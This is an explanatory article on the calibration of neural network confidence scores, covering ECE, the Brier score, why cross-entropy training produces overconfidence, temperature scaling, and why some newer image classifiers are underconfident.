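# Limitations of uncertainty estimates produced by neural networks themselves: overconfidence, missing statistical confidence and poor reviewability

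## What an in-model uncertainty estimate is and how it is judged

Neural networks learn from example data, and nobody can guarantee that a trained network will answer every input correctly. Uncertainty estimation tries to attach to each answer a number for how likely it is to be right. This number usually comes from the same network that produced the answer. An image classifier outputs a probability with its label, a group of networks trained side by side outputs an average and a spread, and a chatbot can put a percentage next to its reply. Engineers want these numbers so that a car can fall back on another sensor, or a clinic can pass a scan to a doctor, when the number is low. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls such an estimate imperative for any model and adds that most models in practical use cannot signal "I don't know".

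Researchers disagree about whether a network should be the source of its own uncertainty estimate. In *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?*, Jöckel and Kläs (2021) saw good reasons to obtain the estimate elsewhere. Their test case was traffic sign recognition.

Suppose a car's camera photographs an 80 km/h sign through a dirty lens, and the network labels it a 50 km/h sign with a score of 99%. Anyone who looks at the sign can see that the label is wrong, but nobody can tell from this one image whether the 99% is wrong too, because a score of 99% allows for one mistake in a hundred and this may be it. More generally, an evaluator can grade a single answer but can grade uncertainty estimates only in groups, by comparing them with the errors that actually occurred (Kläs, 2018, *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty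 in AI and Machine Learning*).

### From raw scores to a percentage

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest value becomes the network's answer, and the value itself becomes the confidence score. With three classes and some invented logits, the misread sign might have come out like this:

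| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 | 1,096.6 | 0.991 |
| 80 km/h | 2 | 7.4 | 0.007 |
| 30 km/h | 1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |

The three values are positive and add to one, which is all that the formal definition of a probability distribution requires. The calculation does not take into account how often the network is right. Halving every logit lowers the score for "50 km/h" to 88%, and doubling every logit raises it to 99.995%. Neither change alters the order of the classes on any image, so the original network and the two scaled versions make the same mistakes and have the same accuracy. Because their percentages differ, at most one version's percentages can match that accuracy.

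In *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Rudner and Toner (2024) argue that because training aims at accurate outputs, there is no particular reason to think a score of 99.9% reliably goes with a higher chance of being right than a score of 95%. They also point out that a softmax cannot represent "none of the above". If a squashed insect covers a digit in a postcode, the model's scores for the ten possible digits still have to add up to one.

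The first of these arguments is a little too strong, and they soften it in an endnote. Networks usually train on a loss called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, which penalises a high score on a wrong label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, exactly when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. This is a reason to think softmax scores might be probabilities of being right. But the result concerns an average over the whole population of inputs, and a network trains on a finite sample, so whether a given network's scores are such probabilities has to be measured.

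### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

The property to measure is calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and the observed frequency of right answers. Guo and colleagues write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the network's label and P̂ for its confidence score, and define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. This condition applies to the average over all inputs with the same score, not to each input. A stricter definition that applied to each input would be nearly impossible to test. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an ICLR blog post, compares such a test to rewinding time and replaying the same day repeatedly to see how often it rains.

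The definition also covers only the class with the highest probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls this top-label calibration and contrasts it with the stronger requirement that the probability of every class match that class's frequency. For the misread sign, the stronger requirement would also apply to the 0.7% that the network gave to "80 km/h". Of all the images given 0.7% for that class, seven in a thousand should show an 80 km/h sign.

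Confidence scores are continuous, so two answers rarely have exactly the same score, and a finite test set cannot check the definition of calibration directly. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins by confidence score. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average score. If the two are equal, the point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, with fewer right answers than the scores imply, and a point above it means underconfidence. One network can show both, in different ranges of its scores. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the diagram back to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The diagram is still commonly used. For example, *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training methods for calibrated networks, judges miscalibration by the distance from the diagonal.

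The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a wide gap may concern five images or five thousand. The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| the number of answers in it, n the number of answers overall, acc the share of right answers in the bin and conf its average confidence score. Take 1,000 sign images and ten bins of equal width, of which the lower five happen to be empty:

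| Confidence score | Answers | Average score | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.56 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.66 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.048 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.072. This imaginary network is overconfident in every bin except the lowest, where 60% of the answers are right but the average score is 56%. Because the formula takes absolute values, the underconfidence in that bin adds to the total instead of cancelling out some of the overconfidence.

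Even with an ECE of seven percentage points, the top bin contains five times as many wrong answers as its scores imply, 10% instead of 2%. A car would act on the answers in this bin without a second check. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.08. Both the ECE and the maximum calibration error vary somewhat with the choice of bins.

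### The Brier score, and why calibration is not enough

An older measure comes from weather forecasting. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. For a classifier, the event is that its answer is right. A stated probability of 0.99 gives a squared difference of 0.0001 when the answer is right and 0.9801 when it is wrong, as with the misread sign.

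Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Jöckel and Kläs use the split in their benchmark:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Group the answers by confidence score. Let group k hold a share wₖ of all answers, with score pₖ and accuracy aₖ, and let a be the accuracy over all groups. Then:

- variance = a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the network is right;
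- resolution = Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)², which is large when the scores separate answers that are mostly right from answers that are often wrong;
- unreliability = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)², which is a squared version of the calibration gap.

The overall accuracy of 0.828 gives a variance of 0.1424. If every answer in a bin of the table has exactly the bin's average score, resolution is 0.0096, unreliability is 0.0055, and the Brier score is 0.1383. Nearly all of the Brier score comes from the network's error rate. Jöckel and Kläs also measure overconfidence as the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that put the error rate too low. In the table, every bin except the lowest contributes to this part, which makes up 0.0054 of the 0.0055.

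The split requires groups of answers that share a score. If every answer has a different score, each group contains one case, whose accuracy is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals the variance, and the whole Brier score counts as unreliability, however good the network is.

If every image received a confidence score of 0.828, whether the lens was dirty or clean, the ECE would be zero, because 82.8% of the thousand answers are right. This estimate would be perfectly calibrated by the formal definition, and its ECE would be better than the overconfident network's. But it would be useless for deciding which signs to double-check, since every image would have the same score. Its Brier score would be only slightly worse than the network's 0.1383. With resolution and unreliability both at zero, it would equal the variance, 0.1424.

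A calibrated estimate can still lack what the post on ICLR Blogposts calls discrimination, the ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. The post gives the example of a classifier that is right half the time. Suppose one estimate assigns 0.6 to half the images and 0.4 to the other half, and the accuracies match. If the system withholds every answer with an estimate below 0.5, 60% of the answers it gives will be right. If another estimate assigns 0.8 and 0.2 instead, again with matching accuracies, the same rule yields 80%. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but so is a constant 0.5, with which the rule withholds nothing and accuracy stays at 50%.

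Poor calibration does not rule out good discrimination either. If the scores are 0.9 for the half of the images classified with 80% accuracy and 0.7 for the half classified with 20% accuracy, they are far too high, but a cut-off at 0.8 still picks out the better half. Miscalibration does make the cut-off harder to choose. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the scores would accept every image, since the scores average 0.8, and would get 50%. With labelled test data, one can set the cut-off properly despite the miscalibration. Without labels, a sound estimate of average accuracy requires calibrated scores. This is a real benefit of calibration, but it concerns averages. According to the post, much of the literature confuses this technical sense of "overconfident" with the everyday one, in which a person is too sure about a particular case.

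The Brier score alone cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because it also reflects other aspects of prediction quality. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a model can be far from the ideal classifier by such a score and still be calibrated. The constant 0.828 is an example.

### Estimates from inside and outside the network

None of these measures depends on where the score came from. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) distinguishes in-model designs, where the model that gives the answer also estimates its uncertainty, from outside-model designs, where an independent component makes the estimate. Softmax scores are in-model estimates, and so is the output of an ensemble, a set of networks whose results are combined. They remain in-model estimates after post-hoc calibration,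 which adjusts the scores using held-out data. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) calls the two designs "model-intrinsic" and "externalized".

The most relevant outside-model method here is the uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced, also using traffic signs as the example. A wrapper treats the network as a black box, groups inputs by factors such as rain or dirt, and gives each group an upper bound on its error rate. In an example from Jöckel and Kläs, a network detects "speed limit 50" three times under different conditions. In dry weather on a German road, the wrapper gives a chance of error below 0.3%. With about 7 mm of rain an hour, the bound rises to 2.1%. When the satellite position is in New York, outside the area the developers built the system for, the bound is 100%.

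These bounds also come with a "confidence" of 0.9999, which is unrelated to a softmax score. A confidence score is a probability attached to one answer, such as 99% for "this is a 50 km/h sign". A confidence level, such as the 0.9999 here, is the share of repeated samples in which a statistical procedure would produce a correct bound. Gerber and colleagues call an uncertainty estimate dependable only if it is a justified upper bound at a chosen confidence level, such as "the error rate here is below 0.3%, at a confidence level of 99.99%". A network's confidence score of 99.7% implies about the same error rate but doesn't show how much data supports it.

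### The three complaints

Jöckel and Kläs object that in-model estimates "tend to be overconfident if not calibrated", come "without statistical confidence", and are "hard to interpret and review by domain experts".

The paper attributes overconfidence to leaving scores uncalibrated or calibrating them on the network's training data. Kläs gave a similar warning in 2018 about estimates that rest on development data. A well-calibrated network therefore does not refute the complaint as worded, though it makes the complaint matter less. The lack of statistical confidence remains a problem even after calibration. The scores are also hard to review, because a traffic engineer can judge whether dirt on a sign plausibly makes misreadings more common but has nothing to examine in a 99% given without explanation.

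A further objection to in-model uncertainty estimates, separate from the three listed, concerns their resolution. Information about how hard it is raining does not help a model tell one sign from another, so a model built for accuracy will tend to discard it, even though it would help a good deal in predicting mistakes.

Each complaint concerns a separate property, so an estimate can pass on one and fail on another. An ensemble with careful post-hoc calibration may produce scores that match its accuracy but still provide no confidence level and no reasoning to inspect. A wrapper that uses the network's own score as one of its factors keeps its confidence level but becomes harder to interpret, as Jöckel and Kläs concede. Calibration also conflicts with statistical confidence, because an upper bound meant to hold at a confidence level of 99.99% has to be higher than the likely error rate. This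 deliberate miscalibration raised the wrappers' measured unreliability in the 2021 benchmark.

An estimate can avoid all three problems and still be poor. Suppose engineers count the network's errors on a representative test set, calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a high confidence level, and report that bound for every image. This estimate is unlikely to be overconfident on average, it has a confidence level, and any engineer can follow how it was derived. But its resolution is zero, because it is the same for every image. Low resolution was also the main reason why the wrappers built only on readable factors had a worse Brier score in that benchmark than the networks' own calibrated estimates.

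## Why training makes networks overconfident

Many networks trained to minimise cross-entropy loss are overconfident, even though the expected loss is lowest when their scores match the true probabilities. This happens because training minimises the loss on a fixed set of examples. Once a network classifies those examples correctly, raising its scores for the correct classes reduces the loss further but doesn't make its answers to new inputs more accurate.

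The arithmetic is easiest with two classes, where the confidence score depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The loss on one case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. Suppose a network classifies every training image and 90% of held-out images (images not used in training) correctly, and produces the same gap on every image.

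| | Gap 2 | Gap 2.2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.982 |
| Loss on a right answer | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Loss on a wrong answer | 2.127 | 2.305 | 4.018 |
| Average training loss (100% right) | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Average held-out loss (90% right) | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.418 |

When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the training loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018. The held-out loss rises from about 0.33 to 0.42, because the loss on each wrong answer nearly doubles. Accuracy stays at 90%, since the higher-scoring class stays the same for every image. The confidence score rises from 88%, which is slightly too low, to 98%, eight points too high.

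The held-out loss for a gap g is log(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.1g. The first term shrinks as the gap grows, while the second grows steadily because one answer in ten is wrong. Their sum is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the score matches the true probability of 90%. The training data has no wrong answers, so the training loss has no second term and falls with every increase in the gap. Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the sources of miscalibration, since training labels are usually "one-hot", with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other, and a lower loss on them means scores closer to 1.

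*No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the side effects of more efficient training methods, cites proofs that real training can keep widening the gap when the classes are separable and the network's logits scale with a power of its weights. The weights and the gaps can then continue to grow after the training error has reached zero. According to the paper, growing gaps also do not have to harm calibration. In the example, going from a gap of 1 (a score of 73%) to a gap of 2 would have improved it. Calibration gets worse when scores rise faster than accuracy.

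### What changed in the networks of the 2010s

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in practice in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet, using CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. They then changed one property at a time:

- **Depth and width.** ECE grew substantially as ResNets became deeper or wider, even though the extra capacity can reduce classification error.
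- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated.
- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights. With more of it, a 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated, and the improvement continued well past the point of best accuracy. By 2015 the leading image classifiers used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier years.

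The effect of weight decay is consistent with the two-class example, since smaller weights tend to give smaller logits. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality. Changing one setting of a network gives fairly good evidence that the setting mattered for that network, but it does not show why. The batch normalisation result in particular had no clear explanation.

The most direct evidence in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is a training curve. The researchers trained a 110-layer ResNet that skips random layers during training, and tracked its test error and its test loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth. Both curves fell immediately. After that, the test loss rose while the test error kept improving, from 29%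 to 27%. The network was overfitting in a way that made its probabilities worse but not its labels. A developer who chose the final version by accuracy would therefore have picked one with worse probabilities than an earlier version.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain how the two curves can diverge. They divide the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain if someone replaced each score with the accuracy observed at that score. (For the Brier score, this is the variance minus the resolution.) When they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times. The version with the lowest total loss therefore had neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error.

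In image recognition, calibration error usually reaches its minimum before refinement error does. Berta and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which the order depends on the data. If most features are uninformative and a few are very informative, refinement error can reach its minimum first. Further training may then improve calibration, so longer training often makes networks more overconfident, but not always.

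### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence is mainly a matter of logits that are too large, dividing them all by one number should cure most of it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method, does exactly this:

q̂ = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

Here z is the list of logits for one input, q̂ is the new confidence score, and T is the temperature, a positive number. At T = 1 the score is unchanged. A higher T lowers the score, and as T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The engineer keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out data. In the two-class example with a gap of 4, that is T = 4 / 2.2, or about 1.8, which lowers the score from 98% to 90%. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted labels don't change.

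For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the same type of network as in the training curve, temperature scaling cut ECE from 12.67% to 0.96%. Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections. One with a separate factor for each class ended up with nearly equal factors and an ECE of 0.90%. Another could mix the logits of different classes, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and left an ECE of 20.09%, worse than no correction. Temperature scaling removed most of the error by adjusting a single number, which is good evidence that the scale of the logits was the main fault in these networks. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already only 0.85%, temperature scaling raised it slightly to 0.91%.

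The method needs held-out data that resemble the data in use. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) avoid the need for a held-out set in *Calibration in One Go* by training the correction together with the network, at a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, they add no parameters and just train the network's final layer more slowly than the rest. On three image datasets, the joint versions generally matched or beat the corresponding post-hoc methods. Training the final layer more slowly plausibly keeps the logits smaller, which would fit the scale explanation. The loss and the data did not change, so the result also shows that overconfidence depends partly on how training proceeds.

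### Overconfidence in a small and correct model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is also overconfident, although it is much simpler than a network large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Logistic regression is in effect a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit z, and turns the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

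Bai and colleagues gave the model every advantage. The labels really do come from a logistic model with some true weights w*, the features follow independent normal distributions, and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of features d. Fitting means minimising cross-entropy with no penalty on the weights. They measure overconfidence at a score p as

Δₚ = p − P(Y = 1 | score = p)

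In the theorem, n and d grow together while their ratio stays fixed. If d/n is small enough, Δₚ converges to a positive number for every p between 0.5 and 1, and this number is roughly proportional to d/n. With ten times as much data, the model would still be overconfident, but only by about a tenth as much.

To see why, think of the fitted weights ŵ as the true weights plus noise from the particular training sample. The noise makes the list of weights, viewed as an arrow, longer than the true arrow and turns it by some angle θ. The true frequency behind a score p is then

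P(Y = 1 | score = p) = E[ σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

where ‖·‖ is the length of an arrow, σ⁻¹(p) the logit that belongs to the score p, and E the average over a standard normal variable Z. Take a true length of 2, a fitted length of 2.2 and an angle of 18 degrees, whose cosine is 0.95. A score of 90% belongs to a logit of 2.20. The factor in front shrinks this to 1.90, which corresponds to 87%. The term with Z stands for everything that affects the label but that the misdirected arrow misses. It moves the true logit up or down at random, and because the sigmoid flattens out towards the top, the downward moves cost more than the upward moves gain. The average comes to about 85%, five points below the stated score.

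The textbook result that logistic regression gets its probabilities right given enough data assumes that the number of features, d, stays fixed while the number of examples, n, grows. The calibration error then shrinks like 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. When d grows along with n, the random part of the error averages out but the bias remains. Bai and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, and their simulations agree with the formula at ordinary values of d and n. With 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the fitted models were overconfident throughout, and more so with less data.

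They also fitted logistic regression to photographs, whose pixel values are not independent normal variables. On 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, the model was overconfident with the real labels. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model, so that it was correct by construction, and refitted it to those labels. It was even more overconfident than before. A mismatch between the model and the real data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

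Even in this idealised setting, training does not always produce overconfidence. Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a specially designed curve and obtained a correct model that was underconfident, though only slightly and only for scores between 50% and 51%. A penalty on the weights is a more practical way to counter overconfidence. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives an exact formula for logistic regression with such a penalty. As the penalty grows, overconfidence shrinks and then turns into underconfidence.

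At the other extreme, the fitted weights grow without limit when there is hardly any penalty and so little data that a straight boundary separates the training classes. Almost every input then gets a score near 0 or 1. The few that get 75% lie almost on the boundary, and only half of them belong to the predicted class.

Clarté and colleagues generated their labels from a curve slightly different from the sigmoid. In one of their examples, the overconfidence levelled off at about 0.001 as the amount of data grew. This tiny remainder comes from the shape of the model, so no amount of data removes it.

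The same geometry shows why temperature scaling works so well. Berta and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes, calibration is perfect exactly when the fitted weight vector has length ‖w*‖ cos θ, where w* is the true weight vector, θ is the angle between the two, and lengths are measured in units that allow for the spread of the features. A fitted vector that points 18 degrees off should therefore be 5% shorter than the true one to compensate for the error in direction, but fitting without a penalty tends to make it longer. Dividing the logits by the right temperature corrects the vector's length without changing its direction.

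Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, reached a similar result for Platt scaling, an older method that multiplies the logit by a factor and adds an offset. With enough held-out data, and under conditions close to those of Bai and colleagues, Platt scaling converges to the best predictor that can be built from the logit. Both proofs concern linear models, whereas the evidence that temperature scaling works for deep networks is empirical.

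### Calibration on training data and on new data

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, looked for one quantity that would account for the scattered effects of depth, regularisation and data. They start from a simple inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This is always true, so by itself it gives no information about networks. Carrell and colleagues informally make two claims about the terms on the right, which they present as empirical regularities with exceptions. First, networks trained with cross-entropy are nearly always well calibrated on their training data. Second, the calibration gap between test and training data is no larger than the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. If both claims hold, a network that does about as well on new data as on its training data must have a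 small test ECE.

Their main experiment used five million synthetic images generated to resemble CIFAR-10. A small vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, learned to tell cars from trucks in 100 passes through 10,000 of these images. Early in training, its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although it still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. By about the thousandth batch, it gave most images a score of 90% or more, and its test ECE had begun to rise. By the end, the training error and training ECE were close to zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

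If every score approaches 100%, the difference between score and accuracy approaches the error rate. In the two-class example, the ECE would approach 10% as the gap kept widening.

For comparison, Carrell and colleagues trained a network on new images in every epoch, a million in all, so that it could not memorise a small set. Its test ECE stayed low throughout. Only the reuse of images differed in this comparison, so it is stronger evidence than a survey of finished networks. The team also found that the bound on the calibration gap held for several other types of network at every stage of training they checked.

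Later work suggests that networks are not well calibrated on their training data at every point in training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the training data began low, rose to a peak and then declined. With an optimiser called Muon, the training ECE ended near zero but the network was severely overconfident on test images, so a low training ECE does not guarantee a low test ECE.

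Morosini and colleagues also proved an upper bound on ECE. It uses the margin m, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, taken at its worst in a small neighbourhood of the input:

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[e^(−m)]

On training data, where almost all margins become large and positive, the bound forces ECE towards zero. A wrong answer has a negative margin, and training does nothing to raise it if the image is outside the training set. In the two-class example with a gap of 4, even ignoring the neighbourhood, the bound is 0.018 on the training data and about 5.5 on the held-out data. ECE cannot exceed 1, so the second bound does not constrain it. The theorem explains good calibration on training data but does not predict how poor calibration will be on other data.

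Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, come closer to a theorem about the calibration gap itself. They use a variant of calibration error that needs no bins. For two-class problems, they prove that the gap between this error on the training data and on the whole population is at most a term for the richness of the model class, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. Richness is roughly how well models of that class can fit random labels. Large networks with no limit on their weights can fit random labels very well, so the theorem allows almost any gap for them. Futami and Nitanda apply it to boosted decision trees, kernel methods and two-layer networks.

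*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a guarantee for training with a squared penalty, which gives some theoretical support to the old observation about weight decay. None of this proves the simpler bound that Carrell and colleagues observed, in which the ordinary generalisation gap is the upper limit. For deep networks, the link with overfitting remains largely empirical. *h-calibration* (2025) reviews training methods meant to reduce overconfidence and likewise finds that they lack compelling guarantees.

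### Whether the explanations agree

The 2017 experiments link overconfidence to capacity and weak regularisation, Bai and colleagues link it to noise in the fitted weights, and Carrell and colleagues link it to the generalisation gap. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for testing all three explanations. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its scores would lower its loss on the whole population. For example, if answers scored at 98% are right 90% of the time, rescoring them at 90% lowers the loss, but no rescoring can help once every score matches its frequency. Temperature scaling searches a very small family of functions for one that lowers the loss.

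Logistic regression fits this picture neatly. At the minimum of the training loss, multiplying all the weights by a common factor can't lower that loss any further. For training cases with logits zᵢ, probabilities pᵢ and labels yᵢ, this means

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) zᵢ = 0

so there is no net overconfidence on the training data, when each case counts in proportion to its logit. The overconfidence that Bai and colleagues proved appears only on new data, just as in the experiments of Carrell and colleagues. Nor does their title contradict the finding about depth and width. The ratio d/n is itself a measure of capacity relative to data, and what they rule out is that a model must be large enough to memorise its training set before overconfidence can appear. Their formula cannot say how much of the 12.67% on CIFAR-100 comes from this source, because it holds for linear models with far more examples than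 features.

The generalisation gap limits how overconfident a network can become, but the scale of the logits determines how close the network comes to that limit. The CIFAR-100 network of that type had a test error of about 27%. If its training error was near zero, as is usual for such networks, the upper limit on its ECE was also about 27%, more than twice the measured value. Temperature scaling then reduced the ECE to below 1% without changing any answers, so the generalisation gap stayed the same. Temperature scaling also worsens calibration on the training images, because a network that gets nearly all of them right is calibrated there only if its scores are near 100%, and a temperature above 1 lowers those scores.

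Overfitting cannot explain one kind of miscalibration. Błasiok and colleagues describe a problem with a single feature x, where one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 50% at −1 and from 50% to 100% at 1, but logistic regression can only produce a smooth curve. Its score is therefore too high just below 1 and too low just above it. Unlimited data would remove any difference between training and test results, but the miscalibration would remain. Carrell and colleagues' rule still holds here only because their first claim, that the model is calibrated on its training data, does not. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of scores, which is probably why that claim is so often true of them.

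The condition also suggests that overconfidence should fade when a network sees an enormous data set only once. Its training loss is then close to its loss on new data, so minimising one nearly minimises the other. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation for the better calibration of newer networks, some of which are even underconfident. Berta and colleagues add that fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further for a particular task, usually involves many passes over a small data set. A well-calibrated network can lose its calibration during fine-tuning, as language models often do in post-training.

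## How well calibrated image classifiers are when measured

Guo and colleagues found the 16.5% ECE in 2017 for one type of network on one set of small photographs. Researchers have since measured hundreds of other image classifiers, and many are not overconfident on the kind of images they were trained on.

In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers and found that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated. The newest networks were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across a picture. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences, which suggests that architecture, a network's basic design, is a major factor.

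The paper also showed that bias in the ECE can distort such comparisons and even reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. ECE adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations don't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network scores 100 answers at 80%. The number of right answers varies by chance, so the measured gap will average about three percentage points. With 100 answers scored at 95%, it will average less than two. A less accurate network, whose scores are lower, can therefore look worse calibrated because of noise alone. Small test sets and narrow bins increase this bias.

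### Newer networks with scores that are too low

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) checked whether calibration had kept improving. They tested six trained networks: three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They mainly used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right and had an ECE of 9.4%. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 3.8%. The other newer networks also had higher accuracy and higher calibration error. The reliability diagrams showed that the scores were too low, the opposite of the overconfidence found in 2017. ECE alone doesn't show this difference, because it measures the size of the error and not its direction. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average score was about 77%,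 nine points below its accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that such caution may be an advantage in medicine, where an overconfident mistake can do great harm. But if a clinic referred every scan with a score below 80% to its doctors, they would have to review many scans that the network had classified reliably.

This miscalibration is easy to correct on familiar images. Temperature scaling can also raise scores, with a temperature below 1. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%, but barely changed the Swin Transformer's. Two more flexible methods did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet: isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, and a method that fits a smooth curve.

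Hekler and colleagues did not investigate why the newer networks are underconfident. They name architecture, larger and more varied pretraining data, and stronger regularisation as possible causes. A common regularisation technique called label smoothing shows how the last of these could work. It replaces the training target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number:

target = (1 − λ) + λ / C

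Here C is the number of classes and λ sets the amount of smoothing. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class is about 90%. Raising the score beyond that increases the training loss, so training no longer favors an ever wider logit gap. If the network classifies 97% of a group of images correctly but gives them all a score of 90%, it is underconfident on that group.

CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, which leaves far too little confidence in the best match. Yet in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP had an average ECE of only 4.4% on ten specialised benchmarks, ranging from 1.6% to 9.1%, with an accuracy of 74.3% and no training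 for these tasks. The two findings are compatible because the probabilities depend on the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before they are converted to probabilities. A small enough temperature turns slight differences in similarity into confident scores.

### When the images change

All these figures for familiar images assume that the network will go on meeting images like those in the test set. A difference between the data behind a network and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Fog or a new camera can cause one. If overconfidence means the average score minus the accuracy, so that underconfidence counts as negative, then simple arithmetic gives

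overconfidence after the shift = overconfidence before + (drop in accuracy − drop in average score)

In most measurements, accuracy drops more than the average score does, so an overconfident network becomes more overconfident. An underconfident network becomes better calibrated, at least at first.

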